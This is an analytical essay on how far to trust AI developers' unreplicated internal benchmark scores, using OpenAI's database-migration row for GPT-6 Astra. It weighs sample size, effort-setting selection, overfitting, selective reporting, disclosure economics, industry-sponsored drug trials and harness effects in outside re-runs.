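# How far to trust AI developers' internal evaluations that no outsider has replicated

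## The database migration score and what was published about it

AI companies usually publish a table of test scores when they release a new model. Most rows are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Universities, non-profit groups and specialist firms built many of these, and outsiders who have the tasks and the model can run them again. Other rows come from vendor-internal evaluations, which the model's developer built, ran and graded itself, using tasks outsiders cannot obtain. These scores may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them directly, so they must choose a discount, which is how far to move the reported score, or the reported lead over a rival, towards what they would have expected without it.

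A row of results that OpenAI published on 3 September 2026 is a good test case. The row, labelled "Internal Database Migration Tasks", is in the coding table of *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the company's new flagship model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 42.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 57.8% and 50.3% respectively. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash have a dash instead of a score.

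A database migration moves an organisation's records to a different database system or a different arrangement of the records. Whoever does it must translate the table structures and stored queries, transfer the data without losing or corrupting any of it, and repair every program that relied on the old arrangement. Migrations are common and slow, and mistakes are expensive, so a firm that sells coding agents has an obvious reason to measure how well its agents do them.

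On the database migration test, Astra scores 21.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest gain of any coding row in the table. The next largest is 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an outside test of work at a computer's command line. Gains on the other four coding rows range from 1.4 to 5.8 points. Much of the evidence that Astra is a big step up in coding therefore comes from a test that no outsider can run.

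### What OpenAI disclosed about the row

Two general notes under the tables apply to the database migration score. The scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much computation a model may spend on reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI doesn't name the setting that scored best. OpenAI also ran its GPT models either in its research environment or through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. It warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because the prompts and tools differ.

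That second note covers only GPT models. OpenAI does not explain how it ran the two Claude models on the migration tasks, which tools they had, or what it did if they refused. For HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians, OpenAI does name the grading model in a footnote and adds that Claude Opus 5 answered when Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5.1 refuse.

The launch page does not give the number of migration tasks. This matters because a gap measured on forty tasks moves far more by chance than a gap measured on a thousand. Nor does it give their source, which could be real customer projects, open-source repositories or exercises that OpenAI's staff wrote for the purpose. The grader is missing too, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Even the percentage is ambiguous. It could be the share of migrations that a model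 finished or an average of partial credit. (The computer-use row for OSWorld 2.0 carries the words "partial score"; the migration row carries no such label.)

The harness, meaning the software around the model in a test, is also unknown. It includes the model's tools, prompts, memory, and time and turn limits. A migration is a long job, and a model that runs out of time halfway through looks much like one that cannot do it. The published score has no error bars or count of runs.

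If OpenAI kept whichever version of Astra did best on these tasks, the score would partly measure that choice. If the tasks or their answers were in the training data, the score would be contaminated. OpenAI addresses neither possibility for this row. Developers have a good reason to keep tasks private, since published ones tend to leak into everybody's training data. But secrecy doesn't keep the tasks out of the training data of the developer who holds them.

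OpenAI publishes details like these for other tests, but the migration row has no footnote. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, a footnote reproduces word for word the extra instructions that Astra received. For ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it lifted the six-hour time limit. A note on OpenAI's internal exploit test gives the number and origin of the tasks.

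The migration row has dashes for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which have scores on every other row of the coding table. Opus 5 is competitive at coding, with 68.1 against Astra's 67.0 on the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Perhaps OpenAI never ran it on the migration tasks. OpenAI explains that the Claude Fable models are missing from some biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions, but it gives no reason for the missing migration scores.

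A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment do not mention the migration test. Neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from the same day. These omissions are little reason to criticize OpenAI, since both documents concern safety and the migration test measures coding skill. OpenAI may also have described the tasks somewhere else. It is fair to object, however, that a customer who reads the score where OpenAI advertises it gets only a label and four numbers.

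### Who built a test, who ran it and who can repeat it

A developer-run score is a score that the developer measured itself, on a public or internal test. External replication means that an outside party checks the same claim and publishes the result. The outsider can do either a re-run, which repeats the same test on the same model, or an independent test, which checks the claim with the outsider's own test.

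OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates a computer. According to OpenAI, the people who created the test reproduced the Claude models' results on its offline version for their official leaderboard.

In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI announced a cheaper model a few weeks after Astra and claimed that it nearly matches Astra on agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps by itself), computer use and professional work. Artificial Analysis tested the new model independently and reported the results in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Astra on two of the firm's own indices, scoring 1 point lower on the general Intelligence Index and 2 points lower on the Coding Agent Index. At least one of the tests the firm ran, GDP.pdf, is also among those OpenAI cited for its claim.

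The table below gives one example of a test for each of these roles. GDPval is a set of office tasks that OpenAI built, and GDPval-AA is an outside version of it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tested Astra before release.

| Who built it | Who ran it | Who can repeat it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The developer alone | Internal Database Migration Tasks |
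| Developer | Developer | Anyone with access to the model | HealthBench Professional |
| Developer | Outsider | The outsider, on any model it can reach | GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis |
| Outsider | Developer | Outsiders, including the test's creators | OSWorld 2.0, as OpenAI ran it on Astra |
| Outsider | Outsider | The outsider, while it has access to the model | UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks |

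An error in OpenAI's own run of HealthBench Professional shows why the third column matters. The launch table gives Astra's score as 63.4%. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values in the system card to correct a misconfiguration, and the card now gives 64.7%. The error was small and the correction raised the score, so there is no need to suspect a motive. An outsider could have found this error by running the public tasks, but only OpenAI can find any similar error in the migration row.

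Outsiders therefore cannot re-run the migration test unless OpenAI releases the tasks or lets someone in to run them. They could still assemble their own set of migrations and give it to the same four models. The scores might be far from 63.9%, since the new tasks could be harder or easier. But if Astra really is better at this kind of work, the models should rank in the same order, with gaps of roughly the same size.

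### The other internal rows

Outside the alignment table, which concerns safety, four rows on the launch page carry the word "internal". MedChemBench is the one on medicinal chemistry.

| Internal test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database migration | 63.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% | 50.3% |
| Data science | 40.9% | 30.5% | – | 34.7% |
| Design | 50.0% | 47.4% | – | 35.8% |
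| MedChemBench | 49.3% | 47.4% | – | – |

Astra leads all four. It also leads most of the tests that outsiders built, so four wins out of four prove little by themselves. Nor do the gains all look inflated: 1.9 points in medicinal chemistry and 2.6 in design are modest things to advertise. And on migration and data science, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below Claude Fable 5, which counts a little against the idea that OpenAI only builds tests its own models win. (Only a little. It costs a company nothing to admit that its old model was behind on the day it starts selling the new one.)

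The harder worry is selective reporting, which means publishing only some of the tests, settings or runs, chosen after seeing the results. OpenAI did publish some results where Astra scored below Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, they scored 61.2 and 65.7. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these, but both are well-known outside measures, and readers would have noticed if the scores were missing or looked them up. If an internal test went badly, OpenAI could leave it out without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders don't know how many such tests OpenAI had to choose from.

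### How 42.7 to 63.9 became "50% higher"

When other people repeat a published score, they tend to stop labeling it as internal. Jocky (2026), in *GPT-6 Is Now in Teable*, told users of a business spreadsheet product that Astra scores "50% higher on database migration tasks in OpenAI's evaluations" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The arithmetic is right. Dividing 63.9 by 42.7 gives 1.496, a relative gain of about 50%, and the absolute gain is 21.2 percentage points. If the score is the share of tasks completed, failures fell by 37%, from 57.3% of tasks to 36.1%. Astra's score is 11%, or 6.1 points, higher than that of Claude Fable 5.1, the best rival in the row. The blog gives the most flattering of these figures. A relative gain is also nearly meaningless without the starting score, because a model that goes from 2% to 3% has improved by 50% too.

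Jocky credits OpenAI but drops the word "internal" and doesn't say that the tasks are closed. A reader could easily mistake the figure for a result on a standard public test. After giving the scores, Jocky promises better data analysis, app building and workflows in Teable, which are different work in a different harness.

AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, another software vendor's post, repeats four of OpenAI's headline scores but warns that they are self-reported, that OpenAI ran them on its own harness, and that independent evaluation has not caught up. It also notes that Astra's score on the mathematics test FrontierMath appears as both 97.6% and 98%, and attributes the difference to the press briefing. However, the launch page gives both figures, 97.6% in the table and a rounded 98% in the text.

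### Whether the row came back

A test that a developer reports release after release becomes somewhat more useful, even if it stays closed, because readers can see how the scores change. For example, the launch table gives Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a public test of scientific work. Weeks later, Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, a report on OpenAI's next launch, gave the same model 68.1%. A changed harness, a different effort setting or chance could explain the 3.5-point difference. Whatever the cause, readers can take the difference as a hint of how far to trust the first figure.

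No second figure for the database migration score seems to have been published so far. Digital Trends lists software engineering, computer use and science tests for GPT-6.1 Sol, launched on 29 September, but no database migration test. Neither the opening text of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* nor IBTimes UK's account of that 17 November launch, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), mentions the test. This is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped it, because a minor row in a long results table might not reach the opening paragraphs or the press.

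In October, a score from a different test, of code translation, was published that is easy to confuse with the database migration score. Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026) relays a report of an internal OpenAI test in which GPT-6.1 Sol translated old business programs from the language COBOL into modern ones. Accuracy was 86.6% at low effort and 97.9% at higher effort. Changing the effort setting alone therefore raised one model's score by 11.3 points, nearly twice Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in database migration, where OpenAI names no effort setting for either model. Online Tech Tips adds that nobody outside the company can check the COBOL figures yet.

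For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI again relied partly on a closed test. It reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, which it calls internal. It also cites Agents' Last Exam, an outside test of professional work with a public leaderboard, and readers can learn much more about that result. IBTimes UK could report that the new Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

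## What statistics and incentives predict about an unreplicated score

Readers can't work out how far luck could have moved the scores on the database migration test without knowing how many tasks it had. But they can ask how many tasks it would need before luck became a poor explanation of Astra's leads.

### How many tasks the migration test would need

Suppose the score is the share of migrations a model finished, so each task is a pass or a fail. If the model would pass a proportion p of all the migrations that could have gone into the test, its result on a single task has variance p(1 − p), and its average over n independent tasks has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true pass rate p. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p.

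*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. It treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. This approach suits the migration test because customers will migrate their own databases, not OpenAI's test cases.

When two models are tested on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two scores' variances. The table shows the results in percentage points for three possible test sizes.

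| Number of tasks | Standard error of Astra's 63.9% | 95% margin on Astra's score | 95% margin on its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | ±13.3 | ±19.1 |
| 200 | 3.4 | ±6.7 | ±9.5 |
| 500 | 2.1 | ±4.2 | ±6.0 |

Astra's 6.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the test has at least about 490 tasks. Its 13.6-point lead over Fable 5 needs about 100 tasks, and its 21.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol needs about 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the lead over Sol unless the test is tiny, but it could easily explain the lead over Fable 5.1, the best rival in the row.

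OpenAI's internal exploit test has only 20 tasks, each built on a security flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On a migration test of that size, the margin of error on a lead would be about 30 points, and even the gain over Sol would be within it.

Even 490 tasks are too few to detect the gap reliably. If Astra's true lead were exactly 6.1 points, half of all tests of that size would miss the threshold by chance. Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap reliably is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d², where d is the gap, v is the variance of the difference on a single task, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For Astra and Fable 5.1, it gives about 1,000 tasks.

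All these figures assume that each model faced its own sample of tasks. OpenAI presumably gave the models the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive method, the paired comparison that Miller recommends. It subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and uses the standard error of those differences. Tasks that both models pass or both fail contribute a difference of zero, so they no longer add much noise. The standard error of the lead shrinks from √(a² + b²) to √(a² + b² − 2rab), where a and b are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results across tasks.

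If r were 0.5, only Astra would succeed on about 15% of the tasks and only Fable 5.1 on about 9%. The threshold would fall from 490 tasks to about 245. Outsiders can't work out those two percentages from the average scores, but OpenAI could publish them, along with the number of tasks, without revealing any of the tasks.

The requirement rises again when tasks come in related groups, as they often do, because a model that fails one task in a group tends to fail the others. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to discarding eight-ninths of the questions. The same problem would arise if OpenAI drew many migration tasks from a few software projects.

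A row with four models also gives the developer several leads to advertise, and each one adds to the chance that at least one looks impressive by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. A simple correction divides the 5% allowance for error among Astra's three leads, which raises the number of tasks needed in the unpaired case from 490 to about 730.

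Published error bars would help, though they may be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical software for testing language models reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the migration score averages partial credit, though, its sampling noise is probably smaller than the pass-or-fail formula gives.

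### Keeping the best effort setting

Sampling error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. But OpenAI's table reports the highest score across effort settings, which biases the result upward.

When two settings are equally good, the higher of their two scores is too high on average. It equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The average is right in the long run, but the distance is never negative. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors. This bias grows to 0.85 standard errors with three settings and 1.16 with five. On a 200-task test, the highest score from five equally good settings would overstate Astra's true score by 3.9 points on average.

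In practice, the developer would test all five settings on the same tasks, which reduces the bias. An easy draw of tasks raises all five scores together, so it doesn't affect which setting the developer picks. The bias comes only from luck that differs between runs. If the scores have a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r).

In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks. The choice of tasks then accounts for a third of the variance, and Astra's score would be biased by 3.2 points. If each task were instead one that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, so that the choice of tasks accounted for four-fifths of the variance, the bias would be 1.8 points.

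The settings may not be equally good, either. If more effort helps a lot, as OpenAI's COBOL figures suggest, the highest setting will score best nearly every time, and mostly not because of luck. The score is then accurate, but for a setting that customers may find too slow or expensive.

OpenAI's note seems to cover the rival models too. If OpenAI tried as many settings for Fable 5.1 as for Astra, the biases in the two scores should roughly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If it tried five for Astra and one for Fable 5.1, two or three points of Astra's 6.1-point lead could come from the choice of setting.

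In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered the same model twice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

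A company that can enter several versions and publish only the best therefore has an advantage. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it launched Llama 4. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they have a stake in the complaint. The two identical copies are still hard to argue with.)

### Using the same test throughout development

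The developer of a private test can also use it long before launch, to choose among the many candidate versions of a model that training produces. Suppose OpenAI's staff ran every candidate on the migration tasks and kept the one with the highest score. They would be selecting partly for skill at migrations, partly for luck, and partly for quirks that suit these particular tasks, such as a habit of checking date formats when a dozen of the tasks happen to depend on dates.

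A re-run would expose the luck, because the model would have to be lucky again, but the quirks would help it just as much the second time. Only an independent test with new migrations could expose those. So when a developer has used a test heavily, new tasks are a better check than an exact repeat of the old ones.

This problem is called overfitting. Repeatedly choosing whatever does well on the tasks is enough to cause it, even without contamination, which is when the model has seen some of the tasks in training.

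Singh and colleagues found some evidence that gains on one test can carry over poorly to others. They trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Training on similar questions affects a score much more than choosing between finished versions does, so we can't use this experiment to estimate how many points OpenAI might have gained by choosing.

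If OpenAI used the migration test to develop Astra, the comparison with Anthropic's models is the least fair, because Anthropic couldn't have selected its models on tasks it didn't have. The comparison with Sol may be fairer, because OpenAI could have used the same test to develop Sol, if the test is old enough.

### Publishing the best three tests out of twelve

A developer that reports only some of its results can appear to lead even when every test is sound. Suppose it has twelve internal tests of 200 tasks each, and its new model is exactly as good as its best rival on all of them. If each model is tested on a separate sample of tasks, the measured gap on each test has a standard error of about 4.9 points. By chance alone, the largest gap in the developer's favour will average 7.9 points, the second largest 5.4 and the third 3.9.

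If the developer publishes those three, readers see a model that wins every internal test they are shown, by an average of 5.7 points, which is close to Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. Each published number was measured honestly, but the true lead is zero. Error bars don't fully solve this, because there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the twelve gaps passes the 95% threshold in the developer's favour.

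Real models are better at some kinds of work than others, so some of the published leads would reflect actual differences in ability. Even those leads would mislead readers about the other nine tests.

### When to read silence as bad news

A classic argument in economics implies that selective reporting shouldn't work. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

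Suppose developers' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers assume that any developer who doesn't publish scored the average, 50. Every developer with a higher score then gains by publishing. Those who still don't publish all scored below 50, so readers should lower their guess to 25, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to publish. This repeats until only the lowest scorers have nothing to gain. Readers should therefore assume the worst about any score a developer withholds, and a developer's best response is to publish every score.

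The argument works only if buyers can tell that the seller is withholding something. Milgrom states this condition explicitly. In another version of the model, the seller reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Because a manager may not have the information, investors can't distinguish one who has nothing to report from one who is hiding bad news, so they can't treat silence as proof of the worst.

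Suppose that, in the earlier example, there is a one in four chance that a developer never ran the test. Developers with scores below 33 will then stay silent. Half of the silent developers never ran the test and would have averaged 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. A reader who understands this should guess that a silent developer would score 33. A developer with a score of 20 therefore does better by saying nothing, even when its readers are perfectly rational.

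Internal tests that a developer never mentions are close to Dye's case, because readers don't know whether the tests exist. A missing score on a famous public benchmark is closer to Milgrom's case and more suspicious, because readers know that the test exists and that the developer could have run it.

The migration row contains both kinds of silence, a missing score for Claude Opus 5 and a missing number of tasks. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI ever ran Claude Opus 5 on these tasks, so they can infer little from the dash in that column. But OpenAI knows how many tasks there are, so by Milgrom's argument, readers should take the missing number as a hint that it is small. They should take it only as a hint, because OpenAI also leaves out the number of tasks for most of the public tests on the page, where it has nothing to hide.

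Internal tests are in one respect worse than the situation in either model, because nobody outside OpenAI can verify the 63.9%. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986), a later paper on selective disclosure, states that its results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements.

### Why a developer might still want an accurate score

Developers use internal tests for more than advertising. They need to know whether a new version is better than the last one, and a company that fools itself about this will waste computing power and release worse products.

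This is a good reason to expect careful measurement but a weaker reason to expect balanced publication, because the engineers can see all twelve results while the public sees three. If the engineers rely on the test for every decision, they also make the overfitting worse.

Customers are another check. On the launch page, OpenAI quotes Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and Jane Street, a trading firm. Both say Astra achieved state-of-the-art results on their internal benchmarks. OpenAI chose the quotations, so they aren't strong evidence about Astra, but they show that some large customers run their own tests. If such a customer found Astra no better than Sol at migrations, it could complain loudly or move to a competitor. A small firm that migrates one database every five years is much less likely to notice.

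OpenAI also sometimes volunteers facts that weaken its own results. On the internal exploit test, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, which makes Astra look seven times as good. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Sol's low score is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's advantage is then a little over threefold. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this by themselves. (The table still has the 5.5%.)

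### What sponsorship does to medical research

Outsiders can't measure the combined effect of these pressures on developers' internal evaluations because they can't repeat the tests. Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when companies study their own products.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

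Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. A careful reader of the methods sections could therefore have missed the problem. Likewise, a good description of an internal AI test may not be enough to show that its result can be trusted.

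*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies sponsor trials of better drugs. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the full sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective relative to the other treatments in the trial when its own maker was the sponsor.

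Oostrom attributes most of this effect to publication bias, meaning that companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. Observable features of trial design explain only about 4% of it, though that estimate is very uncertain. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other reporting rules and norms were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

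Some studies find less effect from sponsorship. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no association between industry involvement and effect sizes in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding, which left few to compare. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched industry-sponsored reviews of many treatments with independent ones. All the sponsored reviews reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the independent ones. The two groups' effect sizes were similar, so sponsors may sometimes distort the interpretation of results more than the numbers.

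The direction of the bias and its main mechanism probably apply to AI too. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million. An internal software test should cost far less, so a developer can run many more of them and quietly drop the disappointing ones. But the estimates of the bias's size don't apply to AI. Cochrane's 1.27 compares how often studies favour the sponsor, not how much they exaggerate, so dividing Astra's 63.9% by 1.27 would be meaningless. Oostrom's 49% comes from psychiatric drugs, whose benefits researchers measure on subjective scales. It is easier to establish whether a database still works after a migration, and a customer can find out much sooner than a doctor can tell which antidepressant works better.

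## What happened when outsiders re-ran developers' scores

Medical trials suggest which way a company's interest biases its results. AI has its own evidence, because outsiders can re-run a developer's evaluation whenever the test is public and they have access to the model. The results are more favorable to developers than the drug trials would lead one to expect. Outsiders get almost the same scores when a model only has to answer questions, but two honest testers can differ by ten points or more on long tasks that require tools, such as database migrations.

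### Eight developers on GPQA Diamond

The most direct comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on other companies' models. It used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Epoch took the best model from each of eight developers, choosing among models released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. It then compared its own score for each model with a published one, mostly from the developer's release paper, blog post or documentation.

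| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
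| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

Epoch ran a z-test on each model to check whether the gap between the published score and its own was larger than chance would produce. It subtracted its own score from the published one and divided the result by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5 that is 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. All eight values are between -1 and 1, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance in either direction. Epoch concludes that most developers' scores align closely with its own, "suggesting that systematic over-estimation is rare". It also found no evidence that anyone had inflated a score by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

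That is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but the z-test can't rule out a small one. The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so Epoch's test would flag a score only if the developer had overstated it by at least about 4 to 6 points. The Mistral row also doesn't belong in the comparison, because Mistral published no score and Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers' scores are higher than Epoch's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher only one time in sixteen.

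Another problem with dividing by Epoch's standard error is that it includes error from the choice of questions. Epoch and OpenAI used the same questions, so if these happened to be easy for GPT-5, both scores went up together, and the choice of questions can't explain a gap between them. For a model that gets about 85% right, the choice of 198 questions alone produces an error of about 2.5 points, which would account for all of the 2.2-point standard error that Epoch gives for GPT-5. Treating the seven gaps themselves as the data gives an average overstatement of 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1.

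Developers' scores were probably about one point higher than those an outsider would get, a gap too small to matter when choosing between models. The developers may have known which prompt suits their model, or Epoch may have lost a few answers to technical faults.

GPQA Diamond is one of the easiest AI tests to reproduce, because the model needs no tools and every question has four possible answers. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average scores from 74% to 80% for one OpenAI model, gpt-oss, when Epoch varied the prompt and the amount of randomness in the model's answers. Repeating the test without changing anything produced a similar spread.

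### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
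| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction (summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue it). The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, their scores differ by 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 points at high effort.

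OpenAI had found the same effect earlier on GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees describe investigating why Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

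None of these numbers is a mistake. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Astra had the best scores so far with both. A customer who will use Astra with those features may well care more about the adapter score.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, which published the article, admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra's gain over Sol was 54.9 points when both used the standard harness, but the mixed comparison puts it at 92.1.

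This matters for the migration row because OpenAI chose the harness for Anthropic's models. OpenAI complains that it has more than once traced a low public score to a tester whose generic harness dropped its model's reasoning. OpenAI's staff could easily make the same mistake with Claude. Developers can reach many companies' models through a common interface that OpenAI designed, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic supports only some of its own features there. If OpenAI ran the Claude models through that interface, it could account for part of Astra's 6.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1. Sol's score is less likely to have this problem, since OpenAI presumably knows how to run its own models.

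The harness effect on ARC-AGI-3 is unusually large, perhaps because those games depend mostly on remembering what happened earlier. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, is closer to a migration. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed". Epoch found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. It considers the harness the largest single influence on the result, especially for weaker models.

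A difference in harness can look like a failed replication. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's harness, against the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported, and attributes the gap to the harness. A gap of eight points is within the range that Epoch found on SWE-bench Verified when it ran a single model in different harnesses, though it would be a serious discrepancy on GPQA Diamond.

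Testers also use different numbers of problems. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble, Epoch uses 484, and the US government's testers use 489. These differences matter less than the harness. Even if a model that solved 70% of the 477 would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

### When the outsider's score is too low

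Outsiders also make mistakes, most of which lower the score. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models, which any company can download and host, through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. Others rejected requests when traffic was heavy or allowed shorter answers than they advertised, and one ignored the effort setting, so a model performed the same at all three levels. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch chart in which one of these models, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with two hosts and below 40% with two others.

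In that experiment, Epoch counted a technical error as a wrong answer if it persisted after up to three retries. It doesn't normally count errors this way in the scores it publishes, so the chart overstates how wrong a careful tester's score would be. But a less careful tester could publish the 40% figure in good faith. New models, which people most want tested quickly, had more of these errors than established ones.

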